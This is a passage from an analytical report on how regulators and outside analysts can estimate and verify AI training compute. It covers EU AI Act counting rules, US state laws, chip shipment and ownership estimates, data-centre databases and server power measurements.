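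The best argument for relying on developers' counts and records is that training compute, as a legal quantity, depends on what the operations were for. Even if a checker could convert a perfect meter reading into operations without error, the total would still include experiments, tests and repeated calculations that the legal figure may leave out, and only records of each job can separate them. Records also remove most of the uncertain terms, because a count based on a model's size and data needs no PUE, MFU or number of chips. Such a count works just as well for a developer that rents a few hundred chips in an ordinary commercial building, which analysts of satellite images are unlikely to notice.

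### Two direct counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both ways of counting. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the parameter-based method is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This approximation omits operations whose number grows with the length of text the model considers at once, so a developer that trains on very long texts needs a fuller count.

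A developer must count a token every time the model trains on it. One model in the guidelines trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. An inspector who looked only at the size of the data set would underestimate the model's training compute by a factor of 164.

Many recent large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the parameters into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The compute calculation for these models uses only the active parameters, meaning those that process a given token. For example, a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens. Using the total number of parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26, twenty times as much, and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Commission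 gives the shortcut only for dense models, but its general definition (operations per pass multiplied by the number of passes) leads to the same answer.

The European Commission applies the hardware-based method to a language model with 1 billion parameters whose developer reported 370,000 H100-hours. Multiplying those hours by 3,600 seconds, a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed MFU of 50% gives about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

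That figure looks too high. The parameter-based method gives the same result only if the model was trained on about 110 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model in the Commission's examples. With 36 trillion tokens, the most in those examples, its compute would be 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP and its MFU about 16%. Perhaps the chips ran far less efficiently than the Commission assumed, or some of the chip-hours went to other work, such as running a larger model for the small one to imitate. The developer could find out from its logs, but the Commission was working from a public document and had to assume the chips' efficiency.

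An inspector with access to the records could check a developer's counts against its hardware use. Suppose the developer logged 750,000 training steps of 16 million tokens each, or 12 trillion tokens, for a dense model with 100 billion parameters. That run would require 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP and, at an MFU of 40%, should have taken about 5 million H100-hours. The inspector can compare this figure with the cluster's job records or a cloud provider's invoices. If the developer had reported only half the tokens, the same chip-hours would imply an MFU of 20%, and the inspector could ask why it was so low. The number of parameters is even easier to confirm, because the inspector can read it from the model file.

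### What the law asks for

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the EU's threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. Developers allocate chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The notification gives the training compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describes how the developer estimated it. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute but sends no notification, so the Commission automatically receives figures only from developers that accept that their models have passed the threshold or will pass it.

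For the others, the Commission can use the AI Act's documentation duty. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The Commission generally counts language models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose. The documentation must include the computational resources used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). Some open-source models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold are exempt.

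A checker could compare the reported compute with the energy figure, but the two may not be independent. According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a developer that does not know a model's energy consumption can base the figure on the computational resources used. The two numbers would then agree even if the reported compute was wrong. Better rules on energy reporting may also take a while, because the Commission gave them low priority for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

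The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes do not suspend or defer these obligations on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Another law firm's summary, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lists no change to the compute threshold and describes wider supervisory powers for the AI Office.

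The threshold could still change. LexisNexis reported that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of it. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments wanted an update and that tens of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within months. The Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

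The American state laws set a higher threshold and require less information about compute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That count includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training on graded attempts at tasks) and other material modifications. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definition. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

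| Law | Threshold (operations) | Status in early December 2026 | Does it require a compute figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force; the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August | Yes, in notifications and documentation |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |

Both state laws require developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must include details such as the release date and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The report does not have to include training compute. Publishing one implies that the model passed 10^26 operations, but not by how much. Someone who estimates compute from electricity use can therefore check the estimate only against the developer's judgement about which side of the threshold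 the model is on.

### What counts as training compute

The European Commission has the most detailed definition of training compute. Its general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes the main training run and the developer's later fine-tuning. It also includes generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces) if the data are not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

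Developers need not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- exploratory research, and failed experiments with synthetic data whose results the developer discards
- training a parent model for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning
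- recalculating intermediate results to save memory.

The guidelines do not directly cover failed main training runs. Under the general rule, a failed run would seem not to count if the developer starts again from scratch, because it added nothing to the finished model's capabilities. If the developer started the next run from the failed run's parameters, the compute would count.

The Commission also uses a narrower definition for models without systemic risk, counting only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The same project can therefore have two correct figures under one set of guidelines.

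Take the 100-billion-parameter model again, and suppose that a larger model with 400 billion parameters generated 4 trillion tokens of private synthetic data for it. The developer kept a tenth of them. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, at about two operations per parameter, so this used 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. To save memory, the developer's chips also repeated the whole forward pass during the main run, which took another 2.4 × 10^24. The remaining amounts are invented:

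| Activity | Operations performed (10^24 FLOP) | Parameter updates only | Commission's cumulative count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Synthetic data, kept | 0.3 | | 0.3 |
| Synthetic data, discarded | 2.9 | | 2.9 |
| Repeated calculations | 2.4 | | |
| Exploratory experiments | 1.5 | | |
| Evaluations and reward models | 0.5 | | |
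| Total | 15.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |

The cumulative count is 40% higher than the narrow one and puts the model over the EU's threshold. Most of the difference comes from text that the developer discarded. If the developer published the synthetic data it trained on, the compute used to generate it would apparently be excluded, and the cumulative count would fall to 8.0 × 10^24 with no change to the model or the electricity used.

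Even a perfect estimate from electricity would give 15.6 × 10^24, nearly twice the narrow count. California's wording does not mention synthetic data. For a project ten times as large, whether the model passed 10^26 could depend on how that omission is interpreted.

The cumulative definition still leaves some ambiguity. The Commission says developers "need not" count the listed items, which still allows them to. A cautious developer that included its repeated calculations would report 13.6 × 10^24.

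The European Commission also accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A report of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be reasonable if the true amount was anywhere from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25. The allowance covers honest uncertainty, such as in an estimate made before training has finished, and does not let a developer report a figure it knows is too low. But a gap between an outside estimate and the report would suggest a breach by itself only if it exceeded 30% plus the outside estimate's own margin of error.

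The definitions in the guidelines are not binding on developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the guidelines do show developers how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

### The problem of self-reported records

Supporters of outside estimates can reply that exact records are of little use if they are false or incomplete. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold controls the logs, the job records and the description of each job. The descriptions matter because several of the Commission's exclusions depend on a job's purpose. A developer could label 2 × 10^24 FLOP of real training as exploratory research without changing its chip-hours or electricity use. To detect this, an inspector would have to trace the finished model back through its saved versions and find out which jobs produced them.

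An inspector is also limited to records that exist and that the developer hands over. The logs could all agree with each other and still leave out a rented site, a problem Parshall calls completeness. Outside estimates of a developer's chips and power can help find such gaps because they give a total to check the records against, so they are useful even to someone who prefers records for the count itself.

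The public has less access to developers' compute figures than regulators do. Wan and colleagues found that many leading companies do not publish their training compute, and the documentation that the AI Act requires goes to officials. In California, the Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers and models SB 53 covers when it recommends whether to update the law's definitions. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

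Penalties and whistleblowers give developers some reason to keep honest records. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the smallest annual revenue that makes a frontier developer "large" under the law. The RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. SB 53 also adds whistleblower protections for employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs a training cluster may be more likely to know that a compute figure is wrong, but might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

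### Who could inspect the records

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their obligations. The office has also opened a whistleblower tool.

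If a developer passes the threshold without notifying the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk and may fine the developer. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes procedures the Commission is drafting for evaluating models, including how to select and involve independent experts. These experts could help check compute, because tracing a model's training history takes specialist knowledge.

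Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an outside audit of training compute. Both laws make large developers publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but those assessments need not cover compute. A developer could still voluntarily hire an auditor, bound by confidentiality, to check parameter and token counts that it would refuse to publish. However, the developer would be choosing and paying the auditor.

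New York may be able to ask large developers for their training compute without a new law. The amended RAISE Act requires these developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years. The New York State Senate text lets that office decide what the statement must contain and consider further reporting requirements.

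## How well the number of chips can be known

In the hardware-based method, estimated training compute is proportional to the number of chips, so a count that is 30% too high makes the estimate 30% too high. Defenders of the first position need an accurate count for one developer. Someone who wants only a ceiling can accept an overestimate but not a count that misses a site, and an inspector of records needs a total to compare the records with. Outsiders know fairly well how many chips the makers sell, less about who buys them, and even less about who uses them.

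### Shipment data

The market-research firms IDC and Omdia estimate how many chips the makers ship, and Omdia also estimates which companies receive them. Much of this research is expensive and proprietary, so an analyst who buys it may be unable to publish the figures behind an estimate. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership acknowledges that its numbers rely heavily on the research that analysts share publicly and are no substitute for the proprietary research.

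Omdia's best-known public figures cover 2024 purchases of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and the higher-memory H200. Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

When firms disagree, outsiders often cannot find out why. Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024. Epoch AI calculates that about a million of those would have to be older models, while a SemiAnalysis chart implies only about 200,000 older chips. Omdia's breakdown by model is not public, so outsiders cannot explain the fivefold difference. Paying for the data does not remove the uncertainty either, since Smith and colleagues had to lower their American estimates when later data showed fewer GPU shipments.

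### From revenue to chips

Nvidia does not regularly publish the number of chips it sells, but it has to report its revenue. An analyst can divide the revenue from one type of chip by its average price:

Chips sold = hardware revenue × share from that chip ÷ average price

The table applies this to Hopper sales in Nvidia's 2025 fiscal year (February 2024 to January 2025). The revenue figures and price come from Epoch AI's data, and the 97% is an assumption within Epoch AI's range of 95–99%.

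| Step | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute revenue | Reported by Nvidia | $102.3 billion |
| Remove software and cloud services | Hardware is 97% | $99.2 billion |
| Remove the H20, a weaker chip for China | 13% of hardware revenue | $86.3 billion |
| Remove Blackwell, the next generation | $11 billion | $75.3 billion |
| Divide by the average Hopper price | $28,200 | 2.67 million chips |

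This treats all the remaining revenue as Hopper sales, although some of it came from cheaper chips. The price is the least certain input. Epoch AI gives a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024, which implies 3.0 million chips at the lower price and 2.4 million at the higher. Customers negotiate discounts, and Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of its revenue pays for other components.

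Analysts had a rare chance to test the method in late 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped four million Hopper chips and six million Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. The Blackwell figure counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so the actual number of chips was three million. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% too low. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents per Blackwell chip, the model's total computing capacity is about 7% below the total from Huang's figures.

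That is a good result, though not a clean test. Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit Huang's statements, which explains some of the agreement on Hopper. Huang's figures were also round. He put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip, while Epoch AI's allocation of Nvidia's reported revenue gives about $126 billion.

### Custom chips

Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and has mostly kept them for its own data centres, so it reports no revenue from selling them. Analysts instead use the revenue of Broadcom, which arranges their production. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year and has said that 65–70% of such revenue comes from custom processors, which is $8 to $8.5 billion. Subtracting the roughly $1 billion that Meta reported spending with Broadcom leaves about $7 to $7.5 billion for Google.

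Dividing spending by the price per chip is harder because Google does not publish that price. Epoch AI estimates it by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging and applying an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin. For the seventh-generation TPU, this gives a median price of $12,000 and a range of $9,800 to $14,700. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money than at Epoch AI's median.

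Estimates scaled up from a few known sites can be far too high, as happened with Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of them. A month later, Amazon said that "1.4 million chips" had "landed", which made the estimate about 1.8 times Amazon's figure.

Epoch AI had estimated that two large Amazon sites used by the AI developer Anthropic held about a million Trainium2 chips, and then added an allowance for chips elsewhere. If that million and Amazon's total are both right, the two sites held nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips, whereas the middle of Epoch AI's later ranges for their share implies a little under 60%. The mistake may therefore have been in the allowance rather than in the estimate for the two sites, but the published figures are not enough to rule out an error in both.

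### Packaging capacity

Analysts can also count chips at a bottleneck in their production. An AI chip needs its processor and its high-speed memory joined in one package, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does this for many of the leading designs with a process called CoWoS. In a 2025 paper in the journal *Joule*, Alex de Vries-Gao used TSMC's packaging capacity to estimate how many AI chips the industry could produce, and from that how much power they would draw. The basic calculation is:

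Chips produced = wafers packaged × packages per wafer × share that work

Packages are assembled on discs called wafers. A chip designer with 10,000 wafers a month could produce 1.8 million chips a year if it got 15 working packages from each wafer, or 2.04 million if it got 17.

Epoch AI estimates TSMC's total capacity by interpolating from reported numbers of wafers per month. The analyst must then estimate how TSMC divided the wafers among its customers. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components, the figures for yields and packages per wafer come from public specifications and analysts' reports rather than direct disclosure. Finished chips may also sit in stock, and Nvidia and AMD report their inventories in dollars, so an analyst has to guess what each unsold chip cost to make.

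Epoch AI runs the calculation in the opposite direction. It takes estimated chip sales from its revenue models, works out how many wafers those chips would have needed, and compares that number with the wafer supply. This can reveal an impossibly high sales figure, but it doesn't provide an independent count of the chips.

Estimating chip numbers from packaging data worked well for Trainium2. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's wafer allocations to forecast that 1.1 million would be produced that year. Adding the about 300,000 that Epoch AI assigns to 2024 gives 1.4 million, the number Amazon later announced. This one success with a single-customer chip is weak evidence that the method would work for Nvidia, which sells to many buyers, because wafer data can't be used to determine which of them received the chips.

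### Who bought the chips and who uses them

Nvidia has repeatedly said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it does not publish each company's share. Epoch AI combines estimates from Bloomberg and Omdia to give Microsoft 21% and Meta 11% in 2024. Applying those shares to the 2.67 million Hopper chips in the worked example gives a rough count for each company, which can be set beside other figures:

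| Company | Share of the revenue-based count | Omdia's estimate | Company statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 561,000 | 485,000 | |
| Meta | 294,000 | 224,000 | 340,000 planned |

The highest figure for Meta is 52% above the lowest. Meta announced its plan in January 2024 but did not confirm whether it had carried the plan out. The other two figures for each company are not independent, because the shares are based partly on Omdia's estimates.

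Capital spending provides a rough check. When Epoch AI kept its estimate of Meta's share at 11% for 2025, Nvidia chips became a smaller part of Meta's capital spending, which seemed unlikely during an AI building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised the share to about 13%. This method suits Meta and Microsoft, which mainly buy from Nvidia. It is less informative for Amazon, whose capital spending also pays for warehouses.

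A count of a company's purchases is still not a count of the chips its AI developers use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that also use their chips for advertising, cloud customers and other work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates use separately from ownership. Epoch AI published these results for December 2025:

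| Developer | Median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 1.3 |

These are the most direct published estimates of how much hardware a developer has. For three of the five, the upper bound is at least twice the lower bound, even before the analyst makes assumptions about MFU or the share of hardware used for training.

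OpenAI's interval is narrower than most because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was about 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW a year later. These figures don't show which types of chip OpenAI used, so Epoch AI had to infer them. OpenAI's power capacity grew 3.2-fold in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of its computing capacity grew 4.5-fold. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from Epoch AI's inferences about the chips. Checking this estimate against OpenAI's electricity use would mean using much the same evidence twice.

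SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval. It has relied mainly on a few very large sites of its own, and its founder, Elon Musk, has posted publicly about them. However, its chip count may become a less useful guide to its training compute, because SpaceX has started renting some of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google.

### Guessing the type of chip

When no company has disclosed which chips a site uses, Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. It assumes Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site that was operating by the second quarter of 2025, and a mixture of two TPU generations for a Google site that opened in the first quarter of 2026.

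The lag matters most when the industry is moving to a new generation of chips. Blackwell chips made up about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2025 and nearly 70% of its compute revenue in the following quarter. If Microsoft took six months instead of three to install its chips, the same building might hold mostly H100s. On the earlier figures for power per chip, 100 MW of IT power supports either about 47,900 B200s, which have the computing capacity of 121,000 H100s, or about 69,000 H100s. Mistaking the H100s for B200s would overstate the site's computing capacity by 75% while understating the number of chips.

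This step also makes Epoch AI's databases depend on one another. Epoch AI uses its sales estimates to estimate who owns the chips, then uses those ownership estimates to assign chips to most sites. For xAI, the ownership estimate comes from the site database. Two of these databases can therefore agree because one uses estimates from the other.

### How much the databases cover

Epoch AI estimates that its site database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Its estimate for September, when the database had ten fewer sites, was 44%. Across the 90% interval for December, the capacity missing from the database ranges from about a quarter of what is listed to more than twice as much as is listed.

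Epoch AI's coverage is much better than that of the leading public dataset of early 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gathered public reports of about 500 large AI systems and estimated that these held 10–20% of existing capacity. The two percentages are defined differently, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of progress.

The share of chips that can be traced also varies widely by chip type and owner. Pilz and colleagues found 20–37% of the H100s that Nvidia had made but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. They found 43% of the chips that Meta was thought to own and none of Apple's. Nvidia's customers and resellers have reasons to publicise their systems, while a company that builds chips for itself has little to gain from describing more than a few. Owners also tend to announce only their largest systems, and some announcements give only a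 vague number, such as "thousands" of chips.

Coverage of the largest training runs matters more for checking a compute report than worldwide coverage does. Pilz and colleagues matched about half of the 25 largest known runs to a computing system, but had official confirmation of the match for only about a third. A database could therefore list the right building without showing which model was trained there.

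Missing sites weaken the three positions to different degrees. A defender of the first could limit the claim to developers whose sites are all large and known. Someone calculating a ceiling can't do this, because one unlisted site makes the ceiling too low and could make an honest report look impossible. Sites below 100 MW are the most likely to be missing, and many of them together could hold a lot of capacity.

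### A hard case in Inner Mongolia

The Chinese company Huawei designs its own AI chips, called Ascend, and runs a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B were operating there, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

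The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because its roofs have far fewer cooling towers than those in the other zones, too few for dense AI servers. They found four apparently complete buildings in the other two zones and used the cooling model to estimate a combined IT power of 286 MW.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* infers from signs of activity that three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026 and the fourth was not. One satellite image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured ghosts around them, which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Cars were also parked outside one building.

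A building can also operate with some of its racks empty. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger New Area. It therefore lists 170 MW as operating in three buildings and expects 216 MW, rather than 286, once the fourth opens. But the 76% is an average that includes other data centres in the area. If Huawei's AI halls were full, the chip count would be nearly a third higher.

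The type of chip is inferred from estimates of Huawei's sales, with a lag of four months. These estimates are much less certain than those for Nvidia, because there is no revenue figure or company disclosure to check them against. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 chips of the two types, Bernstein projected 700,000, and the US Commerce Department projected only 200,000 Ascend chips in total. The Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely in China.

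Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the top is almost four times the bottom. As a plausibility check, they note that their count would be about 11% of the estimated number of 910C chips sold by March 2026, a believable share for one of China's largest sites. But they also used these sales estimates to help decide which chips to assume the site had, so the check can rule out little more than an absurd count.

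The study works well for its own question, because even 141,000 H100-equivalents would leave Horinger far behind Colossus 2, but it would be a poor basis for checking a compute report. The campus probably serves many users, and nobody outside knows how its chips are divided among them. For another large site in the region, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists the chips only as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". Pilz and colleagues describe wider problems with Chinese data, including announcements that combine several sites, give a number of racks instead of chips, or omit the number format behind a performance figure. Fear of American sanctions gives owners another reason for secrecy.

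### When the power figure comes from the chips

To avoid these problems, an analyst might take a site's power from a published energy inventory and estimate the number of chips from that. This helps only if the inventory's power figure was not itself estimated from a chip count.

Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres to estimate the greenhouse-gas emissions of those that run AI. They ranked nine kinds of evidence about a site's power and used the highest-ranked kind available for each site. Reported IT power and validated site power rank highest, followed by estimates based on the number of racks, the floor area, the building and partial information about racks. Estimates based on the number of accelerators rank below all of these, and the last resort is a power figure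 whose meaning is unclear.

The accelerator route is the power-to-chips calculation in reverse. If an inventory lists 14.5 MW because a company announced 10,000 H100s at 1,450 watts each, dividing by 1,450 watts only returns the announced 10,000 chips. This provides no physical evidence for the chip count, even though it looks like a physical check.

Where a number is missing, such as the power of a typical rack, Xie and colleagues fill it in from similar facilities. This is reasonable for estimating a total, because sites above and below the average partly offset each other. But the filled-in value for a single site reflects other facilities, so a developer with unusually dense or half-empty racks would appear typical.

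The inventory's error range also leaves out uncertainty that a checker would need to include. Xie and colleagues estimate that AI data centres used 57.2 TWh worldwide in 2024, with a range of 54.8 to 59.1, or roughly 4% either way. Their simulation varies the filled-in values, the load and the opening dates, but it treats directly observed power figures as exact and deals separately with which sites run AI. The range applies to the global total under those assumptions. Before using a single site's figure, a checker would need to know which of the nine routes produced it, and reject it if it came from an accelerator count or an average of other sites.

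### Better official data

Energy modellers have complained about these gaps for years. In 2024, Masanet, Lei and Koomey argued in *Joule* that analysts needed a "data revolution" to understand AI's energy use, because they lacked basic information about the hardware in use and how its owners run it.

The first half of that complaint has been partly addressed. Huang's totals, Amazon's Trainium2 figure and OpenAI's power disclosures all came later, and Epoch AI now publishes estimates that once existed mainly in commercial databases. But the companies' disclosures are voluntary and could stop. Much less has changed in what is known about how heavily the machines are used. Smith and colleagues still had to rely on experts' opinions for the utilisation of inference servers.

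The European Union has gone furthest in official reporting. Under rules adopted in 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report to a European database each year. The report covers total energy use, energy used by IT equipment, installed IT power, and measures of server and storage capacity. An outsider with the first two figures for a site could calculate its average load and PUE instead of guessing them. However, only aggregated results are public, and the 2024 rules did not require operators to report the number or type of AI accelerators.

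The United States, where most of the largest AI sites are, has less existing reporting to build on. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy-statistics agency, has run pilot surveys of data centres. In early 2024 it dropped an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners' electricity use after the industry sued, which suggests that operators may resist similar questions about AI. An energy survey would go to whoever runs the building, so to count a developer's chips, officials would also have to ask cloud companies which customers were using them.

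## How much computation a kilowatt-hour yields

To convert the electricity a developer's chips used into operations, a checker needs to know how much power a working chip and its server draw, and how much useful arithmetic the chip does while drawing it. Engineers have measured the power draw of H100 servers fairly well. Useful arithmetic is much harder to estimate because it can differ by a factor of two or three between well-run training runs.

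### What a working server draws

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports power measurements made at Brookhaven National Laboratory on a server with eight H100s and a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts. The researchers trained an image classifier and a 13-billion-parameter language model, then ran a stress test that loaded every processor as heavily as possible.

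| Activity | Median power (kW) | Share of rated power |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 | 18% |
| Image classifier, small batches | 4.68 | 46% |
| Image classifier, large batches | 6.26 | 61% |
| Language model | 7.92 | 78% |
| Stress test | 8.43 | 83% |

The highest reading, 8.48 kilowatts, came from the stress test. Language-model training peaked at 8.42 kilowatts, so a real workload can come close to the server's maximum draw, which is well below its rated power.

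A single laboratory server might be unusual, and large models train on thousands of chips that have to wait for each other. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the Brookhaven data with power readings that the cloud company Sustainable Metal Cloud submitted to the MLPerf benchmark. The nine workloads ran on between 1 and 64 servers and included a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The highest average was 7.79 kilowatts per server, or 76% of the rating. GPT-3 on 64 servers averaged 7.67 kilowatts per server. The highest single reading was 8.76 kilowatts, during a 64-server run that lasted about two minutes.

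The researchers then fitted a formula to predict a server's average power:

Average power = idle power + β × log(x) ÷ (α + log(x))

Here x is the number of operations each server does in one training step, α sets how quickly power levels off, and β is the extra power a fully busy server would draw. The estimated β is 6.89 kilowatts for language models and 6.28 kilowatts for image models. These estimates exclude the image classifier with small batches because its chips spent most of their time waiting for data.

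The formula's energy estimates were off by an average of 11% for the workloads used to derive it and 5% for four others. Multiplying running time by the server's rated power gave an average error of 37%, and using only the chips' rated power gave 27%. For a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days, the formula predicts 49 GWh, including cooling and power losses, while the servers' rated power gives 68 GWh.

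These results make power the more dependable half of the conversion, at least for the H100. There is less evidence for the largest runs, which use tens of thousands of chips, and for newer hardware. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) tested Nvidia's B200 and B300, but measured the power of a single chip's board rather than a whole server.

The formula can't be used in reverse to calculate operations from power. Its curve is so flat for large workloads that a thousandfold increase in x, from 10^15 to 10^18, adds less than a quarter of a kilowatt. Also, x counts operations per step, not per second.

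### Why power is a poor guide to useful work

The two image-classifier runs at Brookhaven each went through the same images 200 times and differed only in batch size, the number of images the server processed before each update to the model. The run with small batches drew less power but took over 26 hours instead of about five, so it used about four times as much electricity for the same training (123 kWh instead of 30).

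Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, measured power and MFU (the share of a chip's peak speed that goes to arithmetic the model needs) on six types of chip in almost 3,000 short training runs. Raising the batch size from 1 to 128 increased MFU 36- to 72-fold but power only 1.1- to 2-fold. An A100, the predecessor of Nvidia's H100, drew 189 watts at an MFU of 0.4% and 307 watts at 28%. With tiny batches, the chip spends most of its time moving data through memory, which uses power but adds nothing to the count of operations.

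No competent developer would train a large model at 0.4% MFU. When arithmetic rather than memory was the bottleneck, Enskat and Wiesner found a roughly linear relationship between MFU and power, which suggests that MFU could be estimated from power readings. But each type of chip needs its own calibration, and a single line for the A100 had an average error of 11% in power. At 300 watts, that is 33 watts, or about seven percentage points of MFU. Using a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the error to around 1%, but an outsider would seldom know the batch size. The tests also used one chip at a time, so they left out the waiting and communication that occur in a large cluster.

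Repeated calculations use electricity too. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass to save memory, a quarter of their arithmetic is repetition. Crashes also cause repetition, because training resumes from the last saved version of the model and the chips must redo any work done since that save.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such losses in unusual detail. The AI company Reflection pretrained Beam, its first open-weight model, for 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. (Pretraining is the long main stage of training.) The run recovered from interruptions 103 times. Training typically restarted within ten minutes, but then took another 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went to steps that contributed to the final model. For 1.7 of the remaining days, Reflection used the cluster for something else, and an electricity meter would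 have counted that electricity too.

### MFU in recent training runs

Epoch AI's usual range for MFU in large runs is 30–50%. Recent reports include figures on both sides of it:

| Training run | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100s | 56% |
| Olmo 3 7B | H100s | 43% |
| Olmo 3 32B | H100s | 41% |
| EngGPT2 | A100s | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 21% at steady speed, 18% including slow restarts |

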